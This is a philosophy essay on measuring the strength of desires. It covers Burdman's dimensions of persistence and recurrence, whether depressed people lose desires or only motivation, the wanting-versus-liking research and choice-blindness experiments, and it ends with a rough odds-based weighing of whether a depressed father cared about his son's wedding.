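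The *reward theory* of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder avoids these objections because it takes the valuing to be unconscious. On this theory, someone desires a thing if her brain treats getting it as a reward, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. The more the reward drives this kind of learning, the stronger the desire. Burdman accepts that this is one thing we can mean by a strong desire, but he doubts that it is the essence of a strong desire, partly because the theory seems to imply that people never consciously experience their desires.

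The *motivational account* is the most popular. Burdman bases his version on Mele's idea of a power to produce attempts. He agrees that this power is an important part of desire strength but thinks it leaves out desires that move people to do very little. Many people want world peace but do little about it, and someone who is happy with her life may want it to stay as it is, which needn't involve doing anything.

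The account also covers only what someone wants at a particular moment. A pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries may suddenly crave them, and for ten minutes that desire may feel intense and move her powerfully. A student's desire to graduate lasts for years, including while she sleeps. Philosophers call the craving an *occurrent* desire, because it is active now, and the student's desire a *standing* one. To compare standing desires, we need to know how they behave over time.

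### How often a desire comes back

Burdman proposes two measures for standing desires. One, *persistence*, is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives things that could end it. Professional athletes, for example, keep wanting to win despite years of training, strict diets and stress. Duration alone would be a poor guide, since a vague desire to see Venice can last forty years if nothing tests it.

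*Recurrence* is how often the desire becomes active. In Burdman's example, a teenager, Renata, wants an electric guitar. She thinks about it several times a day, plans how to get the money, imagines her friends' reactions, and finds it hard to put the guitar out of her mind. These are signs of a strong desire even if no single daydream is very intense.

How often someone *feels* a desire is a different quantity from how often she acts on it, as some invented weekly figures show:

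| Desire | Times felt | Times acted on |
|---|---|---|
| A former smoker's desire for a cigarette | 100 | 0 |
| Renata's desire for a guitar | 30 | 1, when she saves some money |
| A man's desire to brush his teeth | 0 | 14 |
| A newspaper reader's desire for a distant war to end | 50 | 0 |

The last row is based on Burdman's case of someone who is sure she can do nothing to help end a war but keeps thinking about it. A tally of actions would put brushing teeth far ahead of all the others. Burdman thinks addictive desires are strong mainly because they keep returning, and some craving questionnaires ask how often cravings occur as well as how intense they are.

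But how often a desire recurs also depends on circumstances. Suppose a woman who lives above a bakery smells bread 100 times a week and wants some on 10 of those occasions, while her sister, who lives elsewhere, smells it 10 times and wants some on 5. The woman has the desire twice as often, but her sister is five times as likely to want bread when she smells it. An investigator who counts desires therefore has to record how often each person was reminded of the thing desired, just as one who counts choices has to record what was on offer.

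### Is there a single quantity to measure?

Burdman concludes that a desire's strength has several dimensions, including felt intensity, value, motivation, persistence and recurrence, and that none is privileged in itself. Which one matters depends on why we are asking. A shopkeeper predicting sales should care about motivation, while a friend offering comfort should probably care about feelings.

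An obvious objection is that this leaves nothing for the phrase "how much she wants it" to refer to. We can still say that one desire is stronger than another if it scores higher on every dimension, but otherwise the ranking depends on how we combine the dimensions. Suppose a man's desire to smoke scores 8 for recurrence and 4 for persistence, and his desire to see his grandchildren grow up scores 2 and 9. If we add the scores, the desire to smoke is stronger, by 12 to 11. If we count persistence double, the desire to see his grandchildren grow up is stronger, by 20 to 16. We can't work out which weighting is right from the desires themselves.

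Burdman answers that desires may really be like this. Many psychologists now think that an emotion such as fear combines feelings, judgements and urges to act, and that no single one of these is what fear really is. If desires are similar, a theory that assigned each desire a single strength would be simpler but wrong.

That is a fair reply, but his examples don't establish his conclusion. They show that the dimensions can vary independently, but so can several effects of one cause. A fever may make one patient shiver and another sweat, yet each has a single body temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a learning-based theory, a desire's strength can stay constant while its effects on action and feeling vary. Such a theory might be true, in which case strength would be a single quantity.

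Until someone can measure such a quantity, though, investigators have to work with the separate dimensions. They can test how closely these rise and fall together, a question Burdman leaves to experiment. If the dimensions nearly always agreed, it would rarely matter which one an investigator used.

### Is a depressed person indifferent?

Depression is probably the most important case in which the felt strength of a desire doesn't match what the person does. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer, 2015) describes two examples. Caitlin Davies recalls wanting to be outdoors with her friends and being unable to get up, however much she wanted to. Russell Goddard knew that his son's wedding would be emotional and that strong emotions made his depression worse. He had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it to prepare for the wedding. It didn't help,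 and he said it broke his heart that he couldn't get out of bed on the day.

Swartzer thinks the natural reading is that Russell cared very much about going but lacked the motivation to go. If so, depression can take away a desire's power to move someone without taking away the desire, and his staying in bed doesn't show he was indifferent.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, makes a similar argument by rejecting what he calls *proportionalism*, the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. He thinks other cases count against it too, such as that of a woman who forgets that she wanted to pay off her credit card. She isn't moved to pay it, but she still wants to avoid the fine.

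There are at least three other explanations of why Russell stayed in bed:

- **He wanted even more to avoid something.** The crowd or the journey may have seemed unbearable. Mariqueo-Russell answers that depressed people who can't get up usually describe a lack of motivation and not a dread of getting up.
- **He was slightly motivated.** Swartzer admits that someone might mistake very weak motivation for none, so he doesn't regard such cases as decisive.
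- **He was sure he would fail.** Some psychologists have compared depression to *learned helplessness*, in which a dog that couldn't escape electric shocks stops trying even when it could. Russell would then resemble Ana, who valued the music certificate but doubted that she could pass.

There is some evidence for pessimism of this kind. Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman (2011), in *Depressed people are not less motivated by personal goals*, compared 23 depressed people with 26 who had never been depressed. The depressed group reported about as much motivation as the other group but were more pessimistic about reaching their goals.

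*Goal fluency, pessimism and disengagement in depression* reports a study of 42 depressed people and 51 others, whose results only partly match those of the other study. The depressed group again thought they were less likely to achieve their goals. But they listed fewer things they hoped to achieve, such as a better marathon time, and no more things they hoped to avoid than the others did. They may have had fewer desires or found making the list tiring. Both studies relied on what people said about their goals, so neither settles whether depression weakens desires.

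Other philosophers think depression often removes desires. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, cites Viktor Frankl's description of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks and no longer responded to threats or punishment. Tully believes they had lost all desire. Andrew Spaid, in his thesis *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*, claims more generally that people with clinical depression want almost nothing. He imagines a woman, Jane, who knows treatment would give her back a normal life but refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing.

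Mariqueo-Russell accepts that depression removes some desires. He suggests that Jane may want to be badly off, though he admits such a general desire is a little contrived. It seems simpler to say Jane has lost desires that Russell kept. If people seek treatment partly because they still want things, it isn't surprising that someone who wants almost nothing refuses it.

So an investigator needs evidence about each person. These are the results we would expect if Russell's illness had one of three different effects:

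| What happens | The desire remains but doesn't move him | He wants to go but expects to fail | The desire is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wedding goes ahead without him | He is upset | He is upset | He feels little |
| Someone convinces him that he could manage it | He stays in bed | He gets up | He stays in bed |
| The family holds the ceremony at his bedside | He is glad | He is glad | He feels little |

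The middle row is useful because it doesn't depend on feelings, which depression can also change. A man who can't enjoy anything may feel nothing at a bedside ceremony he very much wanted. Mariqueo-Russell discusses Tully's example of a severely depressed person who gets no satisfaction from a favourite meal. He suggests the person may have wanted to *enjoy* the meal, so eating it without pleasure doesn't fulfil the desire. The same could be true of Russell and the ceremony.

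Being upset is ambiguous too, because a father who no longer cares about the wedding may be horrified that he doesn't. Gorman (2020) argues in *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* that a depressed person may fail to form the desire she most wants to act on. Someone could check whether this had happened to Russell by asking whether he was upset about missing the wedding or about not minding.

Recovery from depression is limited evidence of whether a person's desires lasted through it. If all of someone's old desires came back as soon as her depression lifted, that would suggest they had been there throughout. Tully points out that some don't come back. Mariqueo-Russell replies that people's desires change over a year anyway, so a desire that never returns may have lasted through the worst of the illness and faded later.

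### Wanting without liking

Relief and joy are also poor measures of desire if people can want things they don't enjoy, or enjoy things they don't want. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" by partly separate processes. They use both words more narrowly than we do in everyday speech. "Wanting" is the pull a reward, or a reminder of it, exerts on someone, and a person can feel that pull towards something she has decided she doesn't want.

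In their best-known experiments, Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without being fed. But when sugar solution was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded in 1998 that the rats still liked the taste. An observer who went by how often the rats chose food would have concluded that they had no interest in it, which was true of their "wanting" but apparently not of their "liking".

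Tully mentions a similar result in people. Some depressed people expect little enjoyment from an activity and aren't motivated to pursue it, but still enjoy it when it happens. Sherdell, Waugh and Gotlib (2012) showed cartoons to depressed people and to people who had never been depressed, and both groups liked them about equally. The participants then chose between cartoons that took different amounts of effort to see. Among participants who had never been depressed, those who liked the funny cartoons more would work harder to see them. Among depressed participants, how much they liked the cartoons didn't predict how hard they would work.

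Critics have questioned how well researchers measure "liking". Rats lick their lips at sugar even after surgeons have disconnected the upper parts of their brains from the brainstem, so the movement may be a reflex that doesn't require pleasure. In a 2016 review of experiments on people, Pool and colleagues complained that researchers often ask how pleasant something would be, which measures expected rather than actual pleasure.

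Wanting and liking may also be less chemically separate in people than in rats. In 2019 Ferreri and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine levels before they listened to music. It increased both their enjoyment and their motivation to hear the music, and a drug that blocks dopamine reduced both. Even so, the cartoon experiment suggests that researchers can't safely use either wanting or liking as a measure of the other, at least in depressed people.

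### Do people notice when they don't get what they chose?

All of this relies on people's reports, and in Alekseev's experiment the students' self-descriptions matched neither his estimates of their ability nor those of their motivation. Experiments on *choice blindness* raise a more basic doubt about such reports.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these occasions, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

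People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

In 2010 the same group set up a stall in a supermarket and had shoppers taste jams and smell teas. After the shoppers chose a favourite, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the jars and asked them to try it again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Someone who sincerely explains why they chose a tea may therefore be describing the one they turned down.

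False feedback can also change what people choose later. In a 2014 study, Johansson and his colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again after the swaps. People became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected but then accepted as their choice. So asking people to explain a preference may help create it. If their explanations agree with their later choices, that doesn't prove that either reflects what they wanted at first.

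Better interviewing seems to help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with faces but guided people through a detailed description of some of their choices. People noticed 80% of the swaps for those choices. They may only have remembered the faces better, and someone can remember a face exactly and still be wrong about why she liked it.

The experiments are good evidence against relying on people's explanations of minor choices between similar things. They are much weaker evidence about whether Russell knew that he wanted to be at his son's wedding. The participants had looked at strangers' faces for a few seconds and had no reason to care which one they got, whereas Russell would surely have noticed if he had been taken to a different wedding.

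### What did Russell want?

Russell's choice, his effort and his own account don't agree. To weigh them, we can ask how likely each would be if he cared a great deal about the wedding and how likely if he cared little. These figures are only rough guesses:

| Evidence | If he cared a great deal | If he cared little | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had electroshock therapy beforehand | 10% | 1% | Caring, by 10 to 1 |
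| He stayed in bed on the day | 45% | 90% | Not caring, by 2 to 1 |
| He said that missing it broke his heart | 90% | 45% | Caring, by 2 to 1 |

If the three are independent and we began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, multiplying the odds gives 10 to 1 that he cared a great deal. His choice counts for little because severe depression often keeps people in bed whatever they want. For a healthy man who cared a great deal, the chance of staying in bed might be 1%. His staying there would then favour not caring by 90 to 1, and a claim to be heartbroken would be far from enough to outweigh that.

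The answer depends mostly on the electroshock therapy, because Russell's words and his staying in bed cancel out as evidence. If his illness would probably have led him to have the therapy however much he cared, a man who cared little might be half as likely to have it as one who cared a great deal. The overall odds that Russell cared a great deal would then fall to 2 to 1.

The evidence isn't fully independent either, because we have only Russell's word for why he had the therapy. If he exaggerated how much the wedding meant to him, he may have exaggerated his reason for the therapy as well. An investigator should check when he had the therapy and ask his family whether he mentioned the wedding at the time. It would also help to know what he did afterwards, such as whether he asked to see the photographs.

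Even then, the therapy shows what he wanted when he agreed to it, and only his heartbreak is direct evidence of what he wanted on the day of the wedding. Together they suggest that the wedding mattered a great deal to him, though his desire to be there barely motivated him that morning. His son would be right not to take his absence as indifference, but anyone planning another family wedding shouldn't count on him to attend.
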